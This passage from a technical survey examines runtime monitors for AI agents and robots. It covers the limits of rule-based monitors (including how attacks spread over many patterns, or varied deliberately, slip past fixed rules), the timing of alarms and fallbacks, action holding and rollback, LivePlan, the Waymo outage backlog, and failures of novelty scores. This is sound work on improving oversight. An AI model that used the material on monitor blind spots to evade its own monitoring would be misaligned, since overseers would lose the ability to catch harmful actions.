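Rules can only block what their authors anticipated. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, turns this objection into a formula. The paper considers monitors whose rules each forbid one pattern, meaning a particular set of tool calls followed within a few steps by a particular final call. If p₁ is the share of attacks that follow the most common pattern, p₂ the share that follow the next, and so on, then the share that n rules can catch is at most

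p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If 90% of attacks follow one pattern, a single rule can catch that 90%, but if attacks are spread evenly over 100 patterns, eight rules can catch at most 8%.

The proof assumes that each attack follows only one pattern, that each rule covers only one pattern, and that the rules don't change. The bound follows almost by definition from these assumptions. In practice, though, one rule often covers many patterns. The rule "No payment before confirmation" blocks every attack that ends in an unconfirmed payment, whatever tool calls came first. In the household tests, one of Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec rules prevented 96 different hazardous scenarios by checking what the robot was about to pour liquid onto.

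Zhang tested a monitor with eight rules, derived from attacks on one model, against attacks on agents running on eight models. All the attacks came from one benchmark, mostly or entirely from its simulated banking tasks. The monitor caught between 6% and 75% of attacks, depending on the model, and did worst where the attacks were most varied. This is good evidence that rules fitted to one model's behaviour may not work on another's.

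It is weaker evidence for the bound itself, because the patterns came only from attacks that the monitor had missed. For the Gemini model with the lowest detection rate, the paper puts the ceiling for eight rules at 27%, but seven patterns in its own list cover 40% of the missed attacks. New rules derived from attacks on that model brought no improvement. Zhang attributes this to the bound, but a ceiling of 27% would still have allowed detection to rise well above the 6% that the monitor caught.

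The paper also proposes using Shannon entropy to measure how varied attacks are and predict whether rules will work. Part of the mathematics is wrong. One result implies that a single rule can catch at most half of attacks when the entropy is 1 bit or more. But if one pattern accounts for 60% of attacks and four others for 10% each, the entropy is about 1.8 bits, and one rule can still catch 60%. An attacker who knew the rules could also vary the attacks deliberately, as Zhang acknowledges.

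The bound matters most for rules that describe how an attack unfolds. A rule that forbids an outcome can cover routes to it that nobody anticipated, but someone still has to identify the outcome and describe it in terms the software can check. A rule that checks for the user's confirmation would still let through the fraudulent invoice described earlier, because the deceived user would confirm it.

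## Whether a fast alarm comes early enough to help

A rule, a probe or a novelty score can be right about a danger and still be useless if its alarm leaves no time to act. After the alarm, the slow stage or a person needs time to choose a response, and the response needs time to work. An alarm therefore helps only if

detection delay + decision time + time to take effect < time to harm.

Suppose a drone is flying at 2.5 metres per second towards an obstacle 6 metres away and will hit it in 2.4 seconds. A fast check raises an alarm after 0.1 seconds, and a language model takes another 3.1 seconds to produce a decision about what to do. If the drone flies on while it waits, it hits the obstacle 0.8 seconds before the decision arrives. But if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared as soon as the alarm sounds, it stops about 4.5 metres short and can then hover until its battery runs low.

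The alarm and the answer are equally fast in both cases, but the alarm prevents the crash only when the drone has something safe to do while it waits. A drone in open air can easily hover, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight, and a car that stops in a busy junction creates a new hazard.

### A planner that buys time

Sinha and colleagues built the drone described earlier, which lands on a red box, to address this problem. Their system, AESOP, uses language models from 2024 or earlier, so its timings are out of date, but it is still the clearest worked design for combining a fast alarm with a slow decision. The table shows how long each part took on average, and how far a drone would travel in that time at 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one simulated flight.

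| Part of the system | Time | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in the image | 0.025 s | 6 cm |
| Small embedding model (110 million parameters) | 0.028 s | 7 cm |
| Large embedding model (7 billion parameters) | 0.32 s | 80 cm |
| Planning the next movement | 0.023 s | 6 cm |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 3.1 s | 7.8 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.9 s | 47 m |

Finding the objects, embedding the description and planning a movement together take 0.076 seconds, during which the drone flies 19 centimetres. The drone can therefore run the whole loop about ten times a second. On the real drone, the team set the fast check's threshold so that the check caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a set of scenes that included unfamiliar objects and blocked landing boxes.

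After an alarm, a larger language model reads a written description of the scene and a list of available fallbacks, then chooses whether the drone can continue or should take a particular fallback. More accurate answers tend to take longer. In a test on written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous scenes when it wrote out its reasoning, and wrongly asked for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones. Without written reasoning, it recognised only 65% of the dangerous scenes. GPT-3.5 with written reasoning replied about six times as fast as GPT-4, but recognised 82% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly asked for a fallback in 28% of the harmless ones.

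The planner has to ensure that any answer the language model gives can still be carried out when it arrives. A simplified example shows why this is hard. Suppose a drone can land at the 3-metre mark or the 8-metre mark along a line. It flies at up to 1.5 metres per second, can reverse instantly, and has to reach the chosen site within 4 seconds of an alarm. When the alarm sounds, the drone is at the 4-metre mark, flying towards a goal at the 0-metre mark. It can reach either site, since it can cover 6 metres in 4 seconds.

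The language model then takes 1.5 seconds to answer. If the drone flies on, it reaches the 1.75-metre mark, 6.25 metres from the far site, but it can cover only 3.75 metres in the remaining 2.5 seconds. To keep both sites within reach, it has to be between the 4.25-metre and 6.75-metre marks when the answer arrives. So it has to turn back a little as soon as the alarm sounds, before it knows where it will land.

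AESOP does this calculation in three dimensions with a realistic model of the drone's movement. At every time step, the planner computes one path to the goal, numbered 0, and one path to each fallback region. Let uᵢ(k) be the command that path i gives k steps from now. Each fallback path has to end inside its own region within a planning horizon of T steps, and the paths have to satisfy two further conditions. One is

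uᵢ(0) = u₀(0) for every fallback i.

This makes the next command on the way to the goal also the first command of every fallback path, so the drone never makes a move that rules those fallbacks out. The other condition is

uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for all fallbacks i and j, during the first K steps.

K is the maximum number of steps the language model may take to answer. The answer determines which fallback the drone will use, so the fallback paths must be identical for the first K steps. Like the Simplex architecture, AESOP acts while a fallback is still reachable, but it must also keep more than one fallback reachable until the model answers.

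When the fast check raises an alarm, the planner keeps the fallbacks available at that moment and then shortens both K and T by one at each step. The drone still makes what progress it can towards the goal, but in practice it usually slows down. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its flight or follows the path to the chosen region.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that this works under three main assumptions. The planner must find a valid set of paths at the start of the flight, the language model must answer within K steps, and each fallback region must be control invariant, meaning a drone inside it can always stay there. A landing site satisfies this because a drone that has landed can remain on the ground.

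Under these assumptions, the drone always stays within the engineers' limits on position, speed and commands, and it can always reach at least one fallback region. If the language model chooses a fallback, the drone reaches that region within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there. With the simulation's 4-second horizon and 0.1-second steps, that is at most 4.1 seconds.

The proof reuses the previous plan. After the drone carries out the first command of a valid path to a landing site, the rest of the path is still valid but one step too short. The drone can stay at the site once it gets there, so the planner can add a command that keeps it there, which gives a valid path of full length. So if a path exists at one step, one exists at the next, and by induction at every later step. After an alarm, the horizon shrinks along with the path, so the planner doesn't need to add a command.

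The theorem does not cover anomalies that the fast check misses. The planner keeps fallbacks available before any alarm, but the drone uses one only if an alarm sounds. Misses can be common. In simulated driving scenes, the small embedding model detected 69% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5% per observation, even with a perfect list of the objects in view. The large embedding model detected 95% at the same false-alarm rate, but it takes 11 times as long. Errors in the slow stage add to these misses. If a fast check catches 90% of dangerous scenes and the language model recognises 89% of those, the drone takes a fallback in only about 80% of dangerous scenes.

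The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the drone avoids the hazard on its way to the fallback. The planner steers around only the obstacles that the engineers built into its limits, so the shared path could lead straight through an unforeseen hazard, such as a flock of birds. The proof assumes that the drone moves exactly as the model predicts, but the model of the real drone left out the cushion of air that builds up under a drone close to a surface. This cushion pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on the blue box, though the drone still landed.

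### How much the planner helped

The team simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared after 1 to 4 seconds. To measure the planner's contribution, they compared AESOP with two other planners that had the same alarm and language model.

| Planner | What it does while waiting for the answer | Flights that reached the chosen fallback |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback paths | Flies on towards the goal | 15% |
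| Fallback paths that ignore the delay | Flies on, updating the fallback paths as it goes | 23% |
| AESOP | Keeps the fallbacks that were available at the alarm | 100% |

This is strong evidence that a fast alarm isn't enough by itself, since all three planners had one. Fallback paths weren't enough either. The second planner always had somewhere to land, but it had often flown out of reach of the language model's chosen site by the time the answer arrived.

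The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks. It follows from the theorem, because the simulation met the theorem's assumptions. It also measures only how often the drone reached the region the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. The simulation assumed that the answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds, which is consistent with another group's measurements of GPT-4 with a conversational prompt. But in Sinha and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 with written reasoning took 19 seconds, too long for a planner with a 4-second horizon.

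For the real drone, the team therefore used GPT-3.5 with written reasoning. They queried it 500 times and set K to 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95% of the answers arrived. They also extended the planning horizon to 10 seconds and limited the drone to 1 metre per second. No answer came late during the flights, but at this setting about one in 20 should be late, and the guarantee doesn't cover those cases. An obvious remedy is a preset fallback, such as hovering, if no answer arrives within K. Sinha and colleagues leave automatic fallbacks to future work.

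A developer building such a system today has to measure K again, because models and network connections have changed. A longer K also means the drone has to stay closer to its fallbacks on every flight, so that it can still reach them after the longer wait.

### Holding and undoing a software agent's actions

A software agent has no physical momentum, so a monitor can usually hold its next action before it takes effect. This makes it much easier for an alarm to come early enough. For example, an unsent email can't harm anyone while a reviewer reads it. Delay still matters for urgent tasks, such as blocking a stolen bank card.

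Holding every action for review is slow. Suppose a review takes 20 seconds and an agent takes 40 steps, two of which are irreversible. Reviewing every step adds more than 13 minutes to the task, while reviewing only the irreversible ones adds 40 seconds. Partnership on AI gives payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as examples of irreversible actions. It counts work in an isolated test environment as reversible, and says actions through outside services may be reversible only under certain conditions. For example, a hotel might refund a booking only until the day before arrival.

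For reversible actions, a developer can use checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's files and data saved at intervals. After an alarm, the system restores the last good copy, so an alarm can come several steps late and still help. Suppose an agent corrupts a price list at step 12 and emails the prices to customers at step 16. If the alarm comes at step 15, restoring the copy from step 11 undoes all the damage. If it comes at step 17, the system can still restore the price list, but customers already have the wrong prices. The time to harm for a reversible mistake therefore ends at the first irreversible action that depends on it.

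A delay of several steps from a monitor that adds up evidence, such as CUSUM, is acceptable while the agent edits files that the system can restore, but not if the first bad step is a payment. The system has to check irreversible actions before they run, whether or not earlier steps looked suspicious. Partnership on AI recommends layers of control that work before an action, while it runs and across steps.

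Rolling back also discards any good work done since the checkpoint, and it can't fix a cause outside the agent, as when Dubey's retries called the same broken tool again.

### A fast check that calls a slower adviser

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, tested LivePlan, a monitor that holds some of a programming agent's actions and lets others run. The agents had to fix reported bugs in open-source software. LivePlan checks each step after the agent proposes it and before it runs. The check uses fixed rules and takes a few milliseconds.

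The rules use two records of the run. One is a graph of the agent's thoughts and actions, in which a loop shows that the agent is repeating itself. The other is the sequence of phases, such as finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code and testing the fix. LivePlan holds an action if the agent is stuck in a loop or is about to edit code before finding the bug, finish without a fix, or submit an untested fix. If the agent has only spent a long time in one phase or revisited an earlier action, LivePlan lets the action run and adds advice. The limit for one phase is seven steps. In ordinary runs, the longest stretch in a single phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed.

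The advice is either a preset message or a suggestion from a stronger language model, which LivePlan calls at most once every five steps. The stronger model's average delay ranged from 6 to 40 seconds, apparently per task. A programming agent can wait that long, but a drone could do so only if it had somewhere safe to hover.

The table shows the share of bugs fixed by agents running on three language models. The bugs come from the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems.

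| Monitoring | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Rules with preset advice | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Adviser every five steps, no rules | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Rules that call the adviser (LivePlan) | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from the stronger model's advice, since consulting it on a fixed schedule also helped. Chance also plays a part, because an agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next. When the researchers kept only the tasks on which two unmonitored runs had the same outcome, LivePlan's gains for the three models fell from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 percentage points to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. LivePlan still ranked first for all three.

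Liu and colleagues argue that advice on a fixed schedule can come too late. In one run, the agent viewed the exact location of the bug at step 10, but the adviser, consulted then, wrongly told it to keep looking. The adviser suggested a fix at the next consultation, after step 15, but the agent had already decided to finish.

LivePlan seems to have gained more from leaving alone runs that were going well than from stepping in sooner. Across the three models, it turned 92 failures into successes and only 11 successes into failures, while advice every five steps turned 99 failures into successes and 44 successes into failures. The paper also reports that LivePlan first stepped in during the first third of the run in all 244 cases across two benchmarks where a failure became a success. That is consistent with early help being better, but it means little without the same figure for runs that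 still failed.

LivePlan's rules are not selective enough for an alarm that stops the agent. They called the adviser in 83% to 94% of these tasks, including many that the agent went on to solve. These calls do little harm because they only produce advice, which costs a few cents. LivePlan also holds an action at most five times in a row before letting it run. This limit keeps an agent from getting stuck on a bug, but a monitor that guards payments should keep holding the action.

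### When every vehicle asks at once

AESOP's limit on waiting time came from sending queries to a language model during a test. Relying on that limit means assuming that the slow stage will answer about as quickly during a real alarm. But a shift in the environment can affect many systems at once, and their simultaneous queries could slow the answers.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how its driverless taxis responded. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage caused what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion,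 and Waymo eventually paused the service. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats figures that Waymo later gave California's regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and had 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes, an average of almost two per car. In 96% of these stalls, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The filing doesn't give the number of stalls in which the car was waiting for an answer to a request, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told city supervisors these requests were the main cause.

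Stopping to wait for help is a reasonable fallback for a single car on a quiet street, but when hundreds of cars did it, they blocked roads that other people needed. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up the crews sent to the fire that had caused the outage. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that the city's records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving the cars in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car's request separately.

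A calculation with invented numbers shows how a slow stage that is normally adequate can fail. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. About 2.7 requests arrive each minute, so most cars get an answer almost immediately. Then the power fails, and each moving car asks once every 50 minutes. Requests now arrive at 16 a minute, faster than the staff can answer them, and a backlog grows. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the backlog levels off once only 500 cars are moving and sending ten requests a minute. The other 300 are stuck, each for about half an hour.

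Doubling the staff would prevent nearly all of this but leave them idle about 87% of the time on an ordinary day. The company told the supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars and can add more when demand rises. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup capacity for such events, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

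Stopping the source of the requests didn't bring immediate relief either. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., hours after the power failed, but the city received the most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m. According to Waymo testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped well early in the blackout, and requests overloaded the remote staff only as evening came. A monitor that tracked the length of the queue, rather than each car's situation, might have raised an alarm earlier. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

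Waymo's main remedy is to answer the cars' shared question once. In a regional outage, it can now message the whole fleet so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, its director of product management says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the example above, this would cut the number of requests without adding staff, but a mistake in the message would reach every car at the same time.

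The message helps only with a problem that the company has already recognised. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026. This time the problem was flooded streets rather than traffic lights. Several cars couldn't find a way through the flooding during a storm and caused traffic jams.

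## Whether familiarity scores measure novelty

A monitor has to be accurate as well as fast. A familiarity score can be high for something new, so the agent continues in a situation nobody tested, or low for something known, so the agent stops unnecessarily. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

### Confidence far from the training data

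Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always become more certain as inputs move away from their training data, when a classifier should become less certain. In these networks, which are very common, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

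Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions. Within one region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input's values plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input by a larger and larger number t, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose a network has two classes, and along this path

f₁ = 0.3t + 1 and f₂ = 0.1t + 2.

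At t = 5, both logits are 2.5 and each class has a probability of 0.5. At t = 50, the logits are 16 and 7, and the first class has a probability of 0.9999. The energy score falls from −3.2 to −16, which also wrongly marks the more extreme input as more familiar.

Images can't be infinitely far from the training data because pixel values have limits, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. For images, Hein and colleagues train the network to give low confidence far from its training data, which worked well without raising its error on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original classes far from the training data.

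These remedies deal with inputs far from the training data. An unfamiliar photograph may be much closer to that data, because its pixel values are in the ordinary range.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Another approach is to train a generative model to learn a probability density p(x) over the inputs themselves, which should be high where the training data are concentrated and low elsewhere. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a model that computes its density exactly. They trained one version on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on pictures of clothing.

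The table gives the results in bits per dimension. A lower figure means a higher density, so the images count as more familiar.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave higher familiarity scores to images unlike their training data than to images like it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of about 1.07 bits per number adds up to roughly 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house-number image about 2^3300 times the density of a typical animal or vehicle image. Two other kinds of generative model made the same error.

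Nalisnick and colleagues trace the error to how much the pixel values vary. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but the variance is 11% to 21% lower in the house numbers, depending on the colour channel. Suppose a single measurement of normal data follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the log density is −x²/2 plus a constant. New data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of x² is 1 for the normal data and 0.25 for the new data, so the new data's log density is higher by 0.375 on average. Small differences like this add up to a very large one over thousands of pixels.

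The same reasoning explains why making photographs greyer raised their likelihood, and why images of a single flat colour scored as more familiar than real photographs. A drone using such a score might rate a blank frame from a covered lens as more normal than any frame from a real flight. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. The mathematical explanation covers a simplified version of Glow and relies on an approximation, but it correctly predicted which other collections would score too high.

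### Why low density can't define an anomaly

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density model wouldn't be enough to detect anomalies reliably, because density depends on the coordinates used to record the data.

Suppose an engineer records the speed r of each of an agent's steps, in steps per second. Speeds range from 0.1 to 1, with density

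p(r) = 1 / (9r²).

The density is 11.1 at the slowest speed and 0.11 at the fastest. A monitor that flags the 5% of steps with the lowest density would flag those faster than about 0.69 steps per second.

Now the engineer switches to a new coordinate z = f(r), where f is increasing and therefore invertible. Stretching a range of values spreads the same steps more thinly, so the new density is

p(r) / f′(r),

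where f′ is the slope of f. For f, take the cumulative distribution function F(r), which is the share of steps with speed r or lower:

F(r) = (10 − 1/r) / 9.

The slope of this transformation is 1/(9r²), which equals p(r), so the new density is p(r)/p(r) = 1 everywhere. The engineer can still recover every original speed, but no step has a lower density than any other. The slope of a cumulative distribution function is always the density, so this works for any continuous variable whose density is positive throughout its range. Le Lan and Dinh extend this result to many dimensions by transforming one coordinate at a time.

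The new coordinate in this example, 1/r, is just the number of seconds per step. An engineer who logged durations instead of speeds would also see a flat density and find nothing unusual.

Other coordinates can reverse the ranking. To give each point x a chosen density s(x), one can use

f(x) = ∫ p(t) / s(t) dt,

as long as s stays above some positive number. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of one normal point and one anomalous point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Some detectors first map their data to a standard bell curve, and this result shows that doing so doesn't solve the problem.

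Le Lan and Dinh argue that density scores can mislead even when nobody chooses coordinates to confuse a monitor, because ordinary coordinates are also arbitrary. Pixel values depend on the camera's sensor and processing, and a language model's inputs depend on how software splits text into tokens. In one of their examples, an image is almost entirely near-black, with about one white pixel in a thousand. People would pick out the white pixels, but a perfect density score rates them as normal as the near-black ones, because the many near-black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times as large. The score instead flags a dark grey that people would barely notice.

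Distances also depend on the coordinates used. In the comparison of 44 image classifiers described earlier, just rescaling the feature vectors made the Mahalanobis distance miss fewer novel images.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, disagree and attribute the high density of house numbers to inaccurate models. Their argument assumes that the two kinds of image don't overlap, in which case a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a density of zero, and a high density must be a modelling error. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight random noise in the pixels makes the two distributions overlap. Developers have to deal with both problems, because real models are imperfect and real coordinates are arbitrary.

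One remedy is to score the ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is the density of a background distribution. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But q is in effect a guess about what anomalies look like, and detection performance can depend heavily on it. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested ratios on images of house numbers at varying brightness. With one background, AUROC fell from 0.995 on the darkest images to 0.312 on the brightest. With another, it was 0.296 on the darkest images and 0.913 at normal brightness.

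Knowing what kind of novelty to expect can matter more than modelling normal data well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the normal readings, a reading scores as more novel the further it is from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Under a badly wrong model centred far below 0, higher readings score as more novel, which raises the AUROC to 0.92.

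### Missing features, not new ones

Scores based on a classifier's logits have a different weakness. Each logit is a weighted sum of numbers called features, many of which rise when a particular pattern is present. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that a low top logit mainly shows that familiar features are missing, not that the network has detected anything new.

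Suppose the logit for "landing pad" increases by 3 for each of three features: a red surface, a square outline and a white letter H. The monitor raises an alarm when the logit is below 5.

| Scene | Features present | Logit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pad | All three | 9 | No |
| Known pad, mostly under snow | Square outline | 3 | Yes |
| Red crate of a kind never seen before | Red surface, square outline | 6 | No |
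| Clear pad with an unknown machine beside it | All three | 9 | No |

The monitor raises a false alarm at the snowy pad because snow hides the pad's familiar features. It misses the crate because the crate has enough familiar features, and it misses the machine because nothing about the machine lowers the logit.

Dietterich and Guyer tested the hypothesis on a network trained to recognise eight kinds of object, such as birds and trains. They blurred the object in each image to find which features depended on it, then showed the network 857 images of other objects, such as cats and buses. Features that respond to the presence of familiar parts accounted for almost all the variation in the novelty score. In the image with the highest novelty score, object-related features lowered the top logit by 7.5 points, and the features that respond to familiar parts contributed 6.2 of those points.

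If the hypothesis is right, hiding a known object should make it look new to the detector. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. Blurring the whole object is an extreme way to hide it, and the detector was already weak, but the change is in the predicted direction.

The evidence is more mixed for Dietterich and Guyer's prediction that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance by using only the features relevant to each class. The largest logit did better by a wide margin on all their test collections. But in the later comparison of 44 networks, the Mahalanobis distance missed fewer novel images than softmax probability or energy, which also use logits. The hypothesis is therefore better at explaining how logit scores work than at predicting which score will do best.

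Dietterich and Guyer did not test a new object beside a familiar one, but they expect a detector to miss the new object. They suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately. That would help with the machine beside the pad, provided the object-finding software can detect unknown kinds of objects.

### What distance and uncertainty measure

Li and colleagues object more broadly that distance and uncertainty scores don't measure what an operator wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A distance score measures how far the input's features are from past ones. An uncertainty score, such as softmax probability, measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label applies. Either score can be accurate and still mislead the operator about whether the input comes from a different distribution.

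Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network's features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this kind of confident confusion the "familiarity trap".

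Even when the features capture the difference between familiar and new inputs, irrelevant features can mask it in the distance score. For networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the new images, and the best features for one collection made detection worse on others.

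Uncertainty scores can flag familiar inputs as new and miss inputs that are new. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, so a classifier that has to choose one label is unsure even though the scene is ordinary. When Li and colleagues used the scores to distinguish such photographs from new images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Striped textures were new to the networks but produced the same confidence as familiar images, so the scores distinguished them no better than chance.

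Results on text were similar. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty scores from a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal examples, the scores missed more than 92% of examples from a different task, built from questions. Flagging 5% of examples at random would have missed 95%.

### A recognised name and an invented answer

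Language models also have internal signals of familiarity, which can be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model to identify groups of internal features, then strengthened or weakened those features in the real model to see how its answers changed.

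Researchers found that "can't answer" features in a language model are active by default when a user asks something. When the person or topic is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress that default. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responds that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers strengthened the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a sport anyway, sometimes chess.

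The model made a similar error without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image classification paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that recognising a name can switch off the default of declining to answer, even when the model has no other information about the person.

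As with the unknown crate in the landing-pad example, one familiar part was enough to make the whole case count as known. An agent could make the same mistake with a supplier whose name it recognises but whose bank details it has never seen.

The evidence comes from a few prompts on one older model. Changing the model's answers took strong interventions, and strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

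### What normal data can't teach

Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector built only from normal data can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which new inputs matter. For example, a monitor that accepts 95% of normal inputs will miss every new input if they all fall within the range it accepts, and the developer could not have predicted this from the training data.

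*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines when detection is learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, meaning that some method can, with high probability, get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, given enough examples. The paper derives a necessary condition for learnability and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in some settings. The assumptions behind those proofs may not hold in practice, so the paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for some practical settings.

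Overlap between normal and new inputs shows how learning can fail. Suppose an input has a density of 0.2 among normal inputs and 0.6 among new ones. If 1% of all inputs are new, the chance that this one is new is

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 3%,

so a monitor that wants the fewest errors should let it pass. If half of all inputs are new, the chance is 75%, and the monitor should flag it. The normal training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't settle which decision is right.

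Under a strict definition of learnability, one number of examples has to be enough for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the impossibility results become positive if the number can vary from case to case. This weaker guarantee is less useful to an engineer, who may know that enough data would work without knowing how much is enough.

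### Better representations

The most direct reply is to use features that distinguish more things. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 80 extra classes as well as the ten it needed to recognise. Its AUROC for detecting ten other, unseen classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the original ten logits. Many of the features became more specialised, although a few responded to more of the images than before.

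Much larger models detect novelty better still, but not perfectly. Li and colleagues tested image encoders up to the largest version of DINOv2. For each one, they trained a linear classifier on labelled normal and new images to estimate how well any score could do with the same features. On their hardest collection, even this classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate more of the images. But the best existing novelty score did worse than the linear classifier at every model size.

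A developer can run the same test on a few hundred examples of the new inputs she most expects. If a classifier trained on labelled examples can't separate them from normal inputs, a different distance formula probably won't either, and she needs a different encoder.

### Training with outliers

Another reply is outlier exposure, in which the developer shows the network unfamiliar examples during training and teaches it to give every known class equal probability on them. This improved detection on most of the sets of new objects that Li and colleagues tried. It didn't help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

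It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on known objects whose appearance had changed. The network had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of inputs, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

Adding a separate class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The guarantee described earlier for the extra class applies to inputs far from all the data, and hamsters are not far enough away.

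### Combining unlike signals

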